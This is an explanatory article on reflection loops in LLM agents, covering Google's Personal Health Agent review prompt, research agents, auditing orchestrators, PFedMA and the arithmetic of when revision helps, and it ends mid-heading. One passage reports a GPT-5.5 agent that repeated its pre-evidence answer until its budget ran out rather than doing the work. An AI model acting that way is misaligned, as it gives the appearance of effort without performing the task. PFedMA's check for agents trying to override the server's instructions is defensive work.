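# Reflection loops in LLM agents: reviewing a draft and questioning other agents before answering

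## What a reflection loop is and what it is compared with

A reflection loop is a step in which an AI system reviews a draft of its answer, decides whether the draft could be better, and acts on that decision before the user sees anything. The step may run once or repeat. Developers add it to assistants that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and write one fragment at a time. Without this step, a system works in a single pass and sends the user whatever it writes first.

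Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their fitness band data, "How can I improve my sleep?" In a single pass, the assistant might give general advice about caffeine and screens, then ask when the user usually goes to bed and gets up. A human sleep coach might well ask the same question, but the band has logged both times every night, so the user has to recall and type something the assistant could have looked up.

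A system with a reflection loop may write the same draft, but it reviews the draft before sending it and finds a question that the band's records can answer. It puts that question to a data agent, a component that analyses the records. If the records show bedtimes ranging from 10:40 p.m. to 1:15 a.m., with the user up at 6:30 every weekday, the rewritten reply can point to the irregular bedtimes, propose a fixed one, and ask about something no sensor records, such as what keeps the user up on the late nights.

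*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Google with a review step meant largely to catch questions that the user's data already answer. The instructions for that step use bedtime as their example. Heydari, Gu and colleagues argue that such questions burden users and reduce their trust in the system. Yet the paper's overview figure includes a sample reply that quotes the user's share of deep sleep (12.7%) and then asks when they go to bed and wake up, whether they have a bedtime routine and whether they feel rested. The questions about routine and feeling rested were fair, because only the user could answer them. But the study's data tables have columns for bed time and wake-up time, so asking for those was needless, and including a review step evidently does not guarantee that it works.

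### The working parts

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training and the text it has been given. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of what the model may lack, and notes that a model without the facts tends to invent an answer. A tool call can supply the missing information. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

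An agent is an LLM that works through a task by making such calls and choosing each step based on the last result. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who decides the order of events. A pipeline follows a sequence its designer set beforehand, even if that sequence contains loops. In an agent, the model decides during the task whether to search, what to search for and how many searches to make. A reflection loop can have features of both. The designers of the Personal Health Agent, for example, fixed when a review takes place but left its outcome to the model.

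When several agents share a task, an orchestrator, usually itself a model call, assigns the work and combines the results. One main agent is responsible for the reply, and supporting agents supply it with information. For a request about improving sleep based on last week's data, Heydari and colleagues' orchestrator picks a coaching agent as the main agent and a data science agent to support it. The system can ask another agent or a tool a follow-up question, which the user doesn't see, or ask the user a clarifying question. In the sleep example, the loop turned a clarifying question into a follow-up question.

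Developers typically pay for each token, and each takes time to produce, so they often set a token budget, a limit on how many tokens the system may use for one answer. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents about fifteen times as many. The number of tokens accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in performance on Anthropic's research test. A system with a loop can therefore beat a single pass simply because it used more tokens. When *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) held the budget for thinking tokens equal, single agents matched or beat groups of agents on questions that require linking several facts.

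An equal budget does not ensure equal work, though. In a test reported in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had extra budget, and the test software rejected its early answers to push it to do more. The agent took about one action and then repeated an answer until the budget ran out. In 50–86% of runs, that answer was the one it had given before looking at anything. On one benchmark, 5% of these runs used the web, compared with 98% of the runs with an orchestrator. The paper attributes the difference to structure, in which a planner requests specific evidence and specialist agents must return it.

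### Three meanings of "reflection"

Researchers use "reflection" for at least three procedures, and surveys such as *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) group them under one heading.

In the simplest reflection loop, the model rereads its own draft with an instruction to find faults and improve it, but receives no new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. A plainer name is reflection without new information.

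When reviewing with new information, the system consults a search engine, a database, a program's output or another agent between the draft and the rewrite. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026) gives a usable definition of "self-reflective" in two parts, monitoring and a control action. Monitoring checks the draft against the evidence and the constraints and looks for what is missing. The control action may be searching again, revising, or declining to answer. In that system, the first pass writes a draft and follow-up questions about its gaps, and the second rewrites the draft using the retrieved material. The paper uses "self-reflective" only for this mechanism and makes no claim about an inner faculty of the model, which is a sensible way to read the word throughout the literature.

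An agent that stores lessons writes a note after a task about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. If the note is mistaken, it can mislead the agent on later tasks, a problem *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error. The damage is limited in a short-lived agent, but in one that runs for weeks, a mistaken note can steer thousands of later decisions. One remedy is to require every note to cite the specific episode behind it. A faulty review of one draft does not affect later tasks unless the system saves the result.

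The sleep assistant reviews its draft with new information, so the natural control is rereading the draft without any. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, treat the presence or absence of new information as the central distinction in the field, since a gain that depends on outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. Evidence for rereading alone is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found no model that gained consistently where human annotators did, and Stav and colleagues found clear gains mainly where answers are easy to check.

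### Origins in 2023

Each of the three meanings goes back to a paper from the spring of 2023, and all three papers tested models that are now several generations old. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but mathematics scores barely changed, because ChatGPT's comment on 94% of its mathematical answers was that everything looked good. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that had failed a task wrote a short account of the failure and read it before trying again. The agent kept only its last three accounts and completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation over repeated trials.

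*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had the model check its draft with a Google search or a code interpreter before correcting it. The paper also compared searching with having the model make up the evidence itself, which is the comparison that matters most for loops that bring in new information. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the right answer rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with search, but only to 46.1 with made-up evidence. Heydari and colleagues name *Self-Refine* as an inspiration for their review step, but the step is closer to *CRITIC* because it calls a data agent.

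### What a system can do with a draft

A system with a draft can send it, rewrite it using the information it already has, ask another agent or a tool, or ask the user. The decision to send or continue is called the gate, and is often a yes or no. The gate depends on a sufficiency judgement, which is the model's assessment of whether it has gathered enough information to answer.

Sending a draft without reviewing it takes no extra work, and for a plain factual request it is usually the right choice. When the request leaves something open, it is better to state an assumption than to make it silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents faced with vague requests, distinguishes agents that state an assumption and go ahead from agents that show no sign of having noticed the gap. For example, if a reply about sleep says that it assumes regular daytime working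 hours, a night-shift nurse can object. If the reply doesn't state that assumption, she gets bad advice with no indication of why.

Rewriting can fix wording, order, or a slip that is visible on the page, but it cannot supply a missing fact, such as a bedtime. To get one, the system can ask another agent or tool a follow-up question. This uses tokens and adds waiting time but takes no effort from the user, and it helps only if some agent or tool has the answer. A clarifying question takes the user's attention and a turn of the conversation, but it is the only way to learn a preference, a constraint or a feeling that nobody recorded. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes this distinction in the prompt for the model that decides whether to ask the user. The model must output either "NO" or one concise question about the user's intent, and the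 prompt rules out questions about data that tools can retrieve.

An agent can combine these options. The sleep assistant questioned its data agent, rewrote the draft, and included a clarifying question in its final reply. It could also have gone through another round, which is why loops need a stopping rule. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) advises setting a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold beforehand, because a reviewing agent can keep finding small faults long after quality has levelled off. It also recommends leaving out the loop when first drafts already meet the need or when the user is waiting for an immediate response.

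### The two questions that the evidence has to answer

Comparing average scores shows whether the loop produces better answers than a single pass, but it doesn't separate the answers that revision corrects from those it makes wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. When most drafts are right, even a modest harm rate can cancel out a high recovery rate, because there are more right answers to make wrong.

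Anthropic advises developers to try a task as a single call first and to measure any workflow against a single-agent baseline. But a finished system with a reflection loop usually also has more agents, more instructions and a larger token budget than that baseline, so the loop may not be the reason it performs better. Isolating the loop's effect requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and leaves the others unchanged, as Gou and colleagues did when they removed the search engine.

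The other question is whether the loop spares users needless questions without suppressing necessary ones. Over-asking means asking for something that the user has already stated, that is irrelevant, or that the system could get from data, tools or other agents. Under-asking means guessing when only the user could supply the missing information. A system that never asks anything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only needless questions.

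*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone on someone's behalf, counts both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones. It separates details that the agent can infer from the user's history from details that only the user knows. By default, even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Other benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and can withhold a detail until the agent asks for it. For the sleep request, a test that counts both errors would mark an assistant down for asking about bedtime and for never asking what keeps the user awake.

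## How published systems carry out the reflection step

Readers can examine the Personal Health Agent's reflection step closely because Heydari and colleagues printed the agent's prompts, the written instructions that the model receives, in a supplement to their paper. In a summary for Google Research, they warn that the work does not describe any product.

An orchestrator running on Google's Gemini model directs three specialist agents. The data science agent writes and runs code on the user's wearable data and health records, the domain expert agent supplies medical and wellness knowledge, and the health coach agent helps the user set goals and deal with obstacles. According to Heydari and colleagues, a coach working without the data science agent will typically ask the user for information such as how long they slept last week. They see this as a reason to run the agents in sequence. If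 all three answer at once and an orchestrator merges the results, the coach writes its answer before it can see any figures.

### From the question to a draft

The orchestrator first works out what kind of help the user wants. Heydari and colleagues analysed 1,370 health queries, surveyed 555 people who had tried an experimental Fitbit feature, and held a workshop with 14 specialists to define four kinds: general health knowledge, insight into personal data, wellness advice and personal symptoms. The orchestrator's prompt divides these into six patterns, each with its own team.

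| The user wants | Main agent | Supporting agents |
|---|---|---|
| A general health fact, or an answer from a health record | Domain expert | None |
| An answer that one source of personal data can give | Data science | None |
| To know why a measurement changed or how it compares with other people's | Domain expert | Data science |
| General advice or a goal | Health coach | None |
| Advice or a goal based on personal data | Health coach | Data science |
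| Advice that needs both personal data and health knowledge | Health coach | Data science and domain expert |

If a question fits several patterns, the orchestrator must choose the one with the most supporting agents. It must also add the data science agent whenever the question might touch on the user's own data, "even just a bit". These rules lead to more model calls, although Heydari and colleagues list simplicity among their design principles. But the reviewing model can question only the agents on the team, so a small team could leave it with no agents to question. For some requests, such as deleting past conversations or fixing a device, the basic Gemini model replies without a team.

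The orchestrator then splits the user's question into a separate question for each agent. The supporting agents answer theirs, and the main agent writes a draft using what they found.

### The reflection prompt

Before the user sees the draft, another model call reviews it. The model receives the user's original question, the names of the main and supporting agents, the planned workflow, the supporting agents' findings, the draft, and the whole conversation so far. Its only stated goal is to keep the system from asking the user for things that the personal data can answer.

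The model replies with a JSON object containing two fields. The `decision` field must be "YES" if further questions to the supporting agents could improve the draft, and the loop then continues. It must be "NO" if any further improvement would need the user's input, and the draft is then good enough to send. The `reflection_questions` field maps each agent's name to the questions for that agent and is empty after a "NO".

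Heydari and colleagues also limit the questions. The model may address only supporting agents, and it must not ask for anything already in their findings. It should involve as few agents as possible and keep its questions minimal and specific. These limits save tokens and waiting time, but the model may fetch too little information.

The prompt has no matching safeguard against asking too few questions. If the coach assumes regular daytime hours in its draft without saying so, no supporting agent can correct it, so the right decision under the instructions is "NO" and the guess stays in the answer.

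### The loop as pseudocode

The published steps fit together roughly like this:

```
choose the main agent, supporting agents and workflow
if there is no main agent:
    send the basic model's answer and stop

rephrase the question for each agent
findings = supporting agents' answers
draft    = main agent's answer, using the findings

repeat:                                   # number of rounds not published
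    decision, questions = review(question, team, workflow,
                                 findings, draft, conversation)
    if decision is "NO": leave the loop
    findings = findings + supporting agents' answers to the questions
    draft    = rewrite(draft, findings)   # prompt not published

send the draft to the user
update the memory
```

A user whose band logs their sleep every night might ask, "How can I improve my sleep?" The wording fits the pattern for general advice, which the coach handles alone, but the orchestrator adds the data science agent because the band's records are relevant. It might ask that agent for the user's average sleep and share of deep sleep over the past month, and ask the coach how to guide someone who wants to sleep better. The data science agent returns the two averages. The coach drafts some general advice and asks when the user usually goes to bed and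 gets up.

The review could then produce this output, which follows the published format:

```
{
  "decision": "YES",
  "reflection_questions": {
    "Data Science Agent": "When did the user go to bed and wake up
                           on each night of the past month?"
  }
}
```

The data science agent looks up the times. The coach then rewrites the reply to focus on the irregular bedtime and asks the user what keeps them up on the late nights. If the review runs again, it should return "NO", because no agent has that information.

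After the reply goes out, the orchestrator updates its memory with the agents' findings and any goals, obstacles and preferences the user has mentioned. The memory lasts between sessions, so the coach can bring up the irregular bedtime a week later without a new analysis. A wrong entry would also persist, and the published prompts include no step for checking old entries.

### What the documents leave unclear

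In the main text, Heydari and colleagues describe the review as a check for coherence, completeness and accuracy, but the prompt in the supplement doesn't fully match that description. It partly covers completeness, because the model should answer "YES" whenever a supporting agent could improve the draft. It contains no instructions for judging coherence or accuracy, and the output format gives the model no way to report a muddled paragraph. If the model spotted a wrong figure, it could only question a supporting agent.

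It is also unclear which agent reviews the draft. According to the main text, the main agent does, which would make the step a form of self-review. But the prompt refers to the main agent in the third person, and the supplement describes the prompts as additions to the orchestrator's role definition, so the orchestrator is more likely the reviewer. In that case, the reviewer and the writer have different instructions but run on the same Gemini model.

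The reviewer can question only the supporting agents already on the team. When the domain expert or the data science agent works alone, there is no supporting agent, so "NO" is the only sensible decision. If the coach's draft contains a doubtful medical claim and the data science agent is the only supporting agent, the reviewer cannot call in the domain expert.

A more serious problem arises when the draft ignores an answer that is already in the findings. Suppose the data science agent reported the bedtimes at the start, but the coach's draft asks for them anyway. The reviewer is not allowed to request the bedtimes again because they are in the findings, and answering "NO" would send the draft with the needless question still in it. The format has no decision that means "rewrite this with what you already have", but adding one would be a small change.

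Heydari and colleagues call the process iterative but give no number of rounds, so the `repeat` in the pseudocode could run only once. The system made 6.5 model calls per query on average, and choosing the team, rephrasing the question, getting one supporting answer, drafting and reviewing once already take five, so a typical query cannot have gone through many rounds. The supplement has no prompt for the rewrite, so readers can't tell whether the main agent revises its draft or starts afresh with more information.

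The paper's overview figure includes a sample reply that asks for the user's bedtime, but the caption does not say whether the reply is a draft or the final answer. The wording would fit either, so the figure alone cannot show that the review failed. If the reply is a draft, it shows the mistake that the review should catch. If it is the final answer, the review missed the exact case written into the instructions, and the lack of a "rewrite" decision may be the reason.

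A longer sample conversation in the supplement looks better. A user who has recently left hospital wants to lower their body mass index and get back to 10,000 steps a day. The first reply cites an index of about 36.1 and an average of 5,463 steps, then asks why these goals matter to the user. Ten of the system's eleven replies end with a question, and none of those questions asks for something that a wearable records. The system uses the user's data less consistently. When the user mentions waking up tired after a full night in bed, the reply explains sleep apnea in general terms and cites nothing from the sleep records. The transcript contains only the messages between the user and the system, so readers can't tell which replies, if any, the review changed.

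### Research agents that check their evidence before writing

Agents that search the web and write reports often have a "reflection" step too, but it may come before any draft exists. Google released a small open-source example of such an agent, which AI Singapore's *LangGraph 101* (2025) explains. LangGraph is a Python framework in which a developer defines a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, each edge is a transition between steps, and all the steps share a record called the state.

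Google's agent turns the user's question into search queries, three at most by default, and runs them at the same time. A model then reads the summaries of the results and fills in a form with three main fields:

- `is_sufficient` is true or false, and holds the model's sufficiency judgement.
- `knowledge_gap` describes what is missing.
- `follow_up_queries` lists further searches that might fill the gap.

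Ordinary code reads the form. If `is_sufficient` is true or the number of loops has reached a maximum, the agent writes its report. Otherwise, the code sends every follow-up query to the search step, again in parallel, and the model reviews the enlarged set of summaries.

The default maximum of two reviews allows only one round of follow-up searches. The model's first review of the summaries, after the initial searches, raises the counter to one, so the agent searches again if the model judges the summaries insufficient. The second review raises the counter to two, and the agent then writes its report whatever the model decides.

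The code passes only the text of each query to the search step, without the description of the gap, and the record that the report-writing step receives has no field for that description. Writing the description may help the model choose better queries. But if the agent reaches its limit with something still missing, the final step gets no notice of it and may write as though the evidence were complete. A more careful design would separate gaps that rule out a useful answer from gaps that can be acknowledged in the report, and would pass on the second kind as limitations to mention.

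Google's agent reflects before it writes its report, so it can notice that a source is missing and decide to search more before using any tokens on prose. It doesn't review the final report, so it can't notice that it has misquoted a source. The Personal Health Agent has to review a draft, because a needless question to the user appears only once it has written the reply.

Microsoft's *Lab 3*, a training exercise for developers, leaves out the sufficiency judgement. After each search, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads the running summary, which eventually becomes the report, and writes a follow-up query about whatever is missing. The loop stops after a fixed number of searches, so the model can't end the search too early or continue it indefinitely, but an easy question gets as many searches as a hard one.

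### Auditing each agent's work

A reviewer can also check the work of the other agents as it comes in. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, describe an orchestrator that alternates between planning and auditing. In planning mode it keeps a board of tasks, notes which tasks depend on others, and hands out those that are ready. In auditing mode it compares an agent's output with the instructions for that task and gives it one of four labels:

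- Completed, if the output meets the requirements.
- Retry, for a temporary fault such as a network timeout or malformed output.
- Needs refinement, for a flaw in the work such as a misread instruction or wrong arithmetic. The orchestrator must explain the flaw, and its explanation guides the next plan.
- Failed, for a refusal, a security violation or a task beyond the agent's abilities.

The Personal Health Agent's review has nothing like these labels and would benefit from them. Its data science agent scored 79.0% in Heydari and colleagues' tests of the code it writes, and they describe the code as unreliable at times. The reflection prompt has no instruction to doubt what that agent reports. If a faulty calculation put the user's bedtime at noon, the coach would receive it as a finding.

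In a worked example from Zhu and colleagues, an office worker leaves a voice message asking what percentage of a company's wholesale distribution was in Europe on March 31, 2018. One agent transcribes the message, another finds the files, and two more read a spreadsheet and a report at the same time. The orchestrator reduces their output to two numbers, 4,928 for Europe and 12,226 in total, and a further agent calculates 40.31%. Every audit in the example passes, so the example doesn't include a retry or a refinement.

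The example shows how an audit could introduce a mistake. To save space, the planner receives only the auditor's summaries, not the agents' full output. The spreadsheet also held the previous year's figure, 5,690. If the auditor had copied that number by mistake, the planner would have had nothing to compare it with. The planning instructions add to the risk by directing the orchestrator to treat intermediate results as true and to schedule checks only when there is a clear sign of error.

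The orchestrator's plan is not audited. An auditor that checks each output against its instructions will approve output that correctly follows badly chosen instructions. This gap is odd because Zhu and colleagues analysed failures in four kinds of multi-agent system and traced only 32.4% to the agents that carry out the tasks, and most of the rest to the orchestrator.

### Rewriting the question between rounds

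*PFedMA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that belong to different data holders, who may not share raw records. A central server sends a question to a few selected agents. Each agent removes private details and returns a conclusion, the claims behind it and the evidence for each claim. The server scores the responses, discards the unreliable ones, merges the rest into a running answer, and rewrites the question for the next round.

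The score adds up three warning signs:

Risk = Int + Evd + α · Con

Int measures suspicious intent, such as an attempt to override the server's instructions. Evd measures how poorly the evidence supports the claims, and Con measures how far the conclusion differs from those of the other agents. The weight α is small because an agent that disagrees with the others may still be right. The server drops any response whose total exceeds a set threshold. It also records each agent's past scores and improvements to help choose which agent to ask next.

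A language model, used without further training, judges intent and evidence, while a fixed calculation of textual similarity measures disagreement. The model sees only what the agents supply and does not look up their sources, so invented but consistent evidence could pass. The printed formula for the evidence warning score is also faulty. It adds marks for support, verifiability and coherence, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts the sum from 1. A claim with a single piece of evidence automatically gets the full mark for coherence, so its warning score is zero or below however weak that evidence is. Averaging the three marks would fix this, and Li and colleagues may have done so in their code.

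All the agents in a round receive the same rewritten question, whereas the Personal Health Agent's reviewer writes separate questions for each agent. A shared question suits agents that hold similar kinds of knowledge, but it would suit the sleep request less well, since only one agent can read the band's records. Repeated rewriting may also lead the system away from what the user wanted, because the server writes each new question using only the previous question and the running answer. Heydari and colleagues avoid this by including the original question in every review.

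The loop ends when the orchestrator decides that it needs no more agents or when it runs out of rounds. Li and colleagues trained the orchestrator to make this decision by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In each round, the reward is the gain in answer quality, minus the average risk score of the responses, minus a penalty that grows with the number of agents consulted. An extra round therefore earns a positive reward only if the gain in quality exceeds the two deductions combined. Measuring that gain requires a known correct answer, which developers have for exam-style questions but not for open-ended ones such as "How can I improve my sleep?"

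### What a published prompt can prove

A prompt is good evidence of a system's design because it shows what information the reviewing model receives, what the designers want the model to do, and which decisions it can express. The prompt can also show limits that a general description leaves out, such as the lack of a "rewrite" decision in the Personal Health Agent.

A published prompt is much weaker evidence of behaviour than code, because a model may not follow its instructions. Heydari and colleagues tell the reviewer to ask few questions, but readers cannot tell from the published prompt whether it did. Google's research agent caps the number of loops in code, and the cap holds whatever the model writes because the model does not control the counter.

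Published code may not match what actually ran. AI Singapore found that the review step in Google's example looks up a setting called `reasoning_model`, which the configuration file never defines. The file defines `reflection_model` instead, and the step that writes the final report has the same kind of mismatch. Microsoft describes its stopping rule as three rounds of research in one place and two iterations in another.

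Checking whether the Personal Health Agent's review works would require its drafts and final replies, along with each review decision and the answers from other agents. A reader could use these logs to count how often the model chose "YES" and how many needless questions were removed as a result. Measuring the benefit to users would require testing the system with and without the review step, because the paper's ratings compare only whole systems.

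### The design choices side by side

| System | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees | Whom it may ask | What stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent, from Heydari and colleagues | The main agent according to the main text, but probably the orchestrator | The question, the conversation, the supporting agents' findings and a draft reply | Supporting agents already on the team | A "NO" decision, with no published limit on rounds |
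| Google's research agent, as explained by AI Singapore | A separate model call | The research topic and summaries of search results, but no draft | A web search tool, with several queries at once | A verdict of "sufficient" or a maximum number of loops, two by default |
| Research exercise from Microsoft | DeepSeek R1 | The running summary that becomes the report | A web search tool, with one query at a time | A fixed number of rounds |
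| Auditing orchestrator from Zhu and colleagues | The orchestrator, in auditing mode | One agent's output and the instructions for its task | Any agent, through the next plan | The planner's decision that the task is complete, or a limit of 20 steps |
| PFedMA, from Li and colleagues | A separate judge model and a similarity calculation | Each agent's conclusion, claims and evidence | Agents chosen by subject and past record | The orchestrator's decision to stop, or a maximum number of rounds |

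## What theory says about when a second look pays

Published designs show how a review step works, but not when it is worth having. Part of the answer follows from arithmetic, without an experiment. If every answer is either right or wrong, revision can change a system's accuracy only by correcting a wrong draft or spoiling a right one.

Let A be the initial accuracy, the share of drafts that are right. Revision corrects some of the wrong drafts, at the recovery rate, and spoils some of the right ones, at the harm rate. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, combines the two effects in one formula:

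Change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

With a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%, revising 1,000 drafts has these effects:

| Initial accuracy | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 25 | +17.5 points |
| 70% | 120 | 35 | +8.5 points |
| 89% | 44 | 44 | about 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −0.5 points |
| 96% | 16 | 48 | −3.2 points |

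The break-even accuracy is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the recovery rate and the rate at which revision spoils right drafts, here 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. Revising every draft raises accuracy if first drafts are right less often than that, but lowers it if they are right more often, even though revision is eight times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a right one.

Better models therefore have less to gain from revising everything, because they produce fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to spoil. In this example, each extra point of initial accuracy reduces the gain by 0.45 points. At 96% initial accuracy, revision would raise accuracy only if the harm rate were below about 1.7%. A stronger model may spoil fewer right answers, but its remaining mistakes are probably the hard ones, so its recovery rate may fall too. A weak model can gain despite a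 high harm rate. Zhang measured one that spoiled 19% of its right answers and still gained 25 points, because only 17% of its first answers were right.

Sleep advice has no single right answer, but the formula also works for a narrower test, such as whether a reply avoids needless questions. In that case, A is the share of drafts that already pass.

### Repeating the revision

The same limit applies to repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic repeatedly, holding both rates constant, and shows that accuracy converges to the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the break-even point. In the example, a model that starts at 50% reaches 67.5% after one round, 77.1% after two and 82.4% after three, and eventually approaches about 89%. A model that starts at 90% falls to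 89.5%, then 89.2%, and approaches the same limit.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. They used eight models, most of them now two or more generations old, and eight sets of questions, and the fit was close. But in all of those tests the models reread their answers without new information. The rates are much less likely to stay constant when a loop fetches facts. Once the data agent has supplied the bedtimes, asking for them again corrects nothing, so most of the benefit should come in the first round.

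### Choosing which drafts to reopen

Yang and colleagues also show that if the system never spoils a right answer, accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as the recovery rate is above zero. A perfect gate would have this effect, because it would reopen only wrong drafts. A real gate can send a wrong draft, which misses a possible correction, or reopen a right one, which uses extra computation and risks spoiling it.

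Suppose a system reopens 70% of its wrong drafts and 20% of its right ones, with the same recovery and harm rates as before. At an initial accuracy of 90%, it corrects 28 drafts in every 1,000 and spoils 9. Accuracy rises by 1.9 points, whereas revising every draft would lower it by half a point. At an initial accuracy of 50%, the system gains 13.5 points, four fewer than if it revised every draft, because it leaves too many wrong drafts unrevised. Comparing a gated system only with a single pass would hide that loss, so Zhang recommends also comparing it with always revising.

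Spotting a wrong answer is also different from predicting whether a revision will help. A draft that looks doubtful may still be wrong after a second attempt, in which case reopening it only uses more compute. The prediction is easier for the sleep assistant, because its reviewer can see a question about bedtime in the draft and knows that the band records bedtimes.

The accuracy formula treats a correction and a spoiled answer as equal and ignores computation. Zhang gives a more general measure of a gate's benefit over sending every first draft:

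Benefit = share of drafts reopened and corrected − λ × share reopened and spoiled − η × average added computation

The weight λ sets how many corrections it takes to make up for one spoiled answer, and η sets how heavily computation counts against the benefit. In the 90% example, the benefit before computation is 2.8 − 0.9λ points, so it shrinks from 1.9 points at λ = 1 to 0.1 points at λ = 3. The gate in that example reopens a quarter of all drafts, so if the computation for a hundred revisions counts as much as one correction, the benefit falls by another 0.25 points and becomes negative at λ = 3. Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0. A wrong answer is equally bad for the user whichever pass produced it, so a higher λ makes most sense when the answers that revision spoils matter more than the ones it corrects.

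A gate saves computation only if it acts before the step that uses the most compute. A system that writes a revision and then picks the better of two answers has already generated both. The Personal Health Agent is in between, because it reviews every draft but asks follow-up questions and rewrites only after a "YES".

### What rereading cannot add

The recovery rate depends on what the reviewer has to work with, and rereading a draft cannot supply a missing fact.

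*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a formal argument about this kind of limit, aimed at systems whose agents pass messages to one another. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. According to the theorem, no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else. Call the right answer Y, the full text available to a single agent C, and the messages that a group of agents writes from that text M. Because M comes entirely from C, it cannot carry more information about Y:

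I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, or how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The paper then uses the inequality to show that the lowest error rate achievable with C is no higher than the lowest achievable with M. An agent with C could write the same messages itself, apply whatever rule the group uses to get from M to an answer, and make the same mistakes.

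When a model criticises its own draft, it draws on the question, the draft and what it learned in training, so an ideal reader with the same information could already have worked out everything in the critique.

The argument assumes such an ideal reader. The proof compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, and it does not include the equal token budgets that the paper enforces in its experiments. Real models don't make the best possible use of what they read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an encrypted message. In theory, the message holds as much information as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with limited power, decrypting it creates usable information without adding any new fact. A second look can help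 in the same way. For example, a critic may notice, without opening another record, that a proposed schedule exceeds a factory's capacity (adapted from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, 2026).

The equal-budget paper tests what happens when a model cannot make good use of its context. In its experiment, Qwen3-30B read corrupted text before answering questions that link four facts. A single agent beat a chain of agents when 30% of the text was masked or replaced by random words, but the chain won at 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the chain a clear lead, so its benefit seems to come from separating good information from bad.

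Length can have a similar effect. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a trade-off between the errors that build up as one agent's context grows and the information lost when it hands a summary to a fresh agent. From measurements on a bookkeeping task, they predicted that handing over every five steps would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps. It did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested only one model and ran no test near the predicted crossover. The Personal Health Agent's reviewer is unlikely to benefit from a shorter context, because it receives the whole conversation and all the findings along with the draft.

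### What another agent's answer adds

The data-processing argument also assumes that the messages come entirely from text the single agent already has. A follow-up question to the data agent breaks this assumption, because the bedtimes were never in the coach's context. The equal-budget paper leaves tools out of its scope, but *On the Reliability Limits* covers them. According to Anchan and Sen's summary of its theorem, a group of agents cannot beat one ideal decision maker with the same information unless the group gets new signals from outside, such as tool outputs.

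The gain comes from access to the records, however, not from having a second agent. A single agent that could query the band directly would get the same facts. An experiment meant to show that a reflection loop helps by questioning other agents should therefore give the single-pass system the same data access.

An answer also has to contain the fact that the reader needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging those estimates. For the same reason, "When did the user go to bed each night?" is a better follow-up question than "Does the user have a sleep problem?"

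When messages must be short, a coach can do better by requesting specific data than by receiving as much as will fit at the start. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that knew an error code and another that held a repair manual with 16 or 64 yes/no entries. The agents could deliver only 64 tokens. Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent sent its code and the second replied with the matching entry, but only 74 when the second agent, not knowing the code, sent as many entries as would fit. A draft can serve the same purpose as the error code because it shows which of the band's records the reply needs.

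The advantage of asking disappeared when a compact format let the whole manual fit within the limit. But when the larger Qwen model received all 1,024 entries of a manual, it got 22 of 25 cases right, compared with 25 when the agents asked first. Allowing it more reasoning tokens closed the gap. Asking can also fail. A Gemma model from Google left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then produced 35 correct answers, compared with 37 from sending entries blindly.

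### The value of a question

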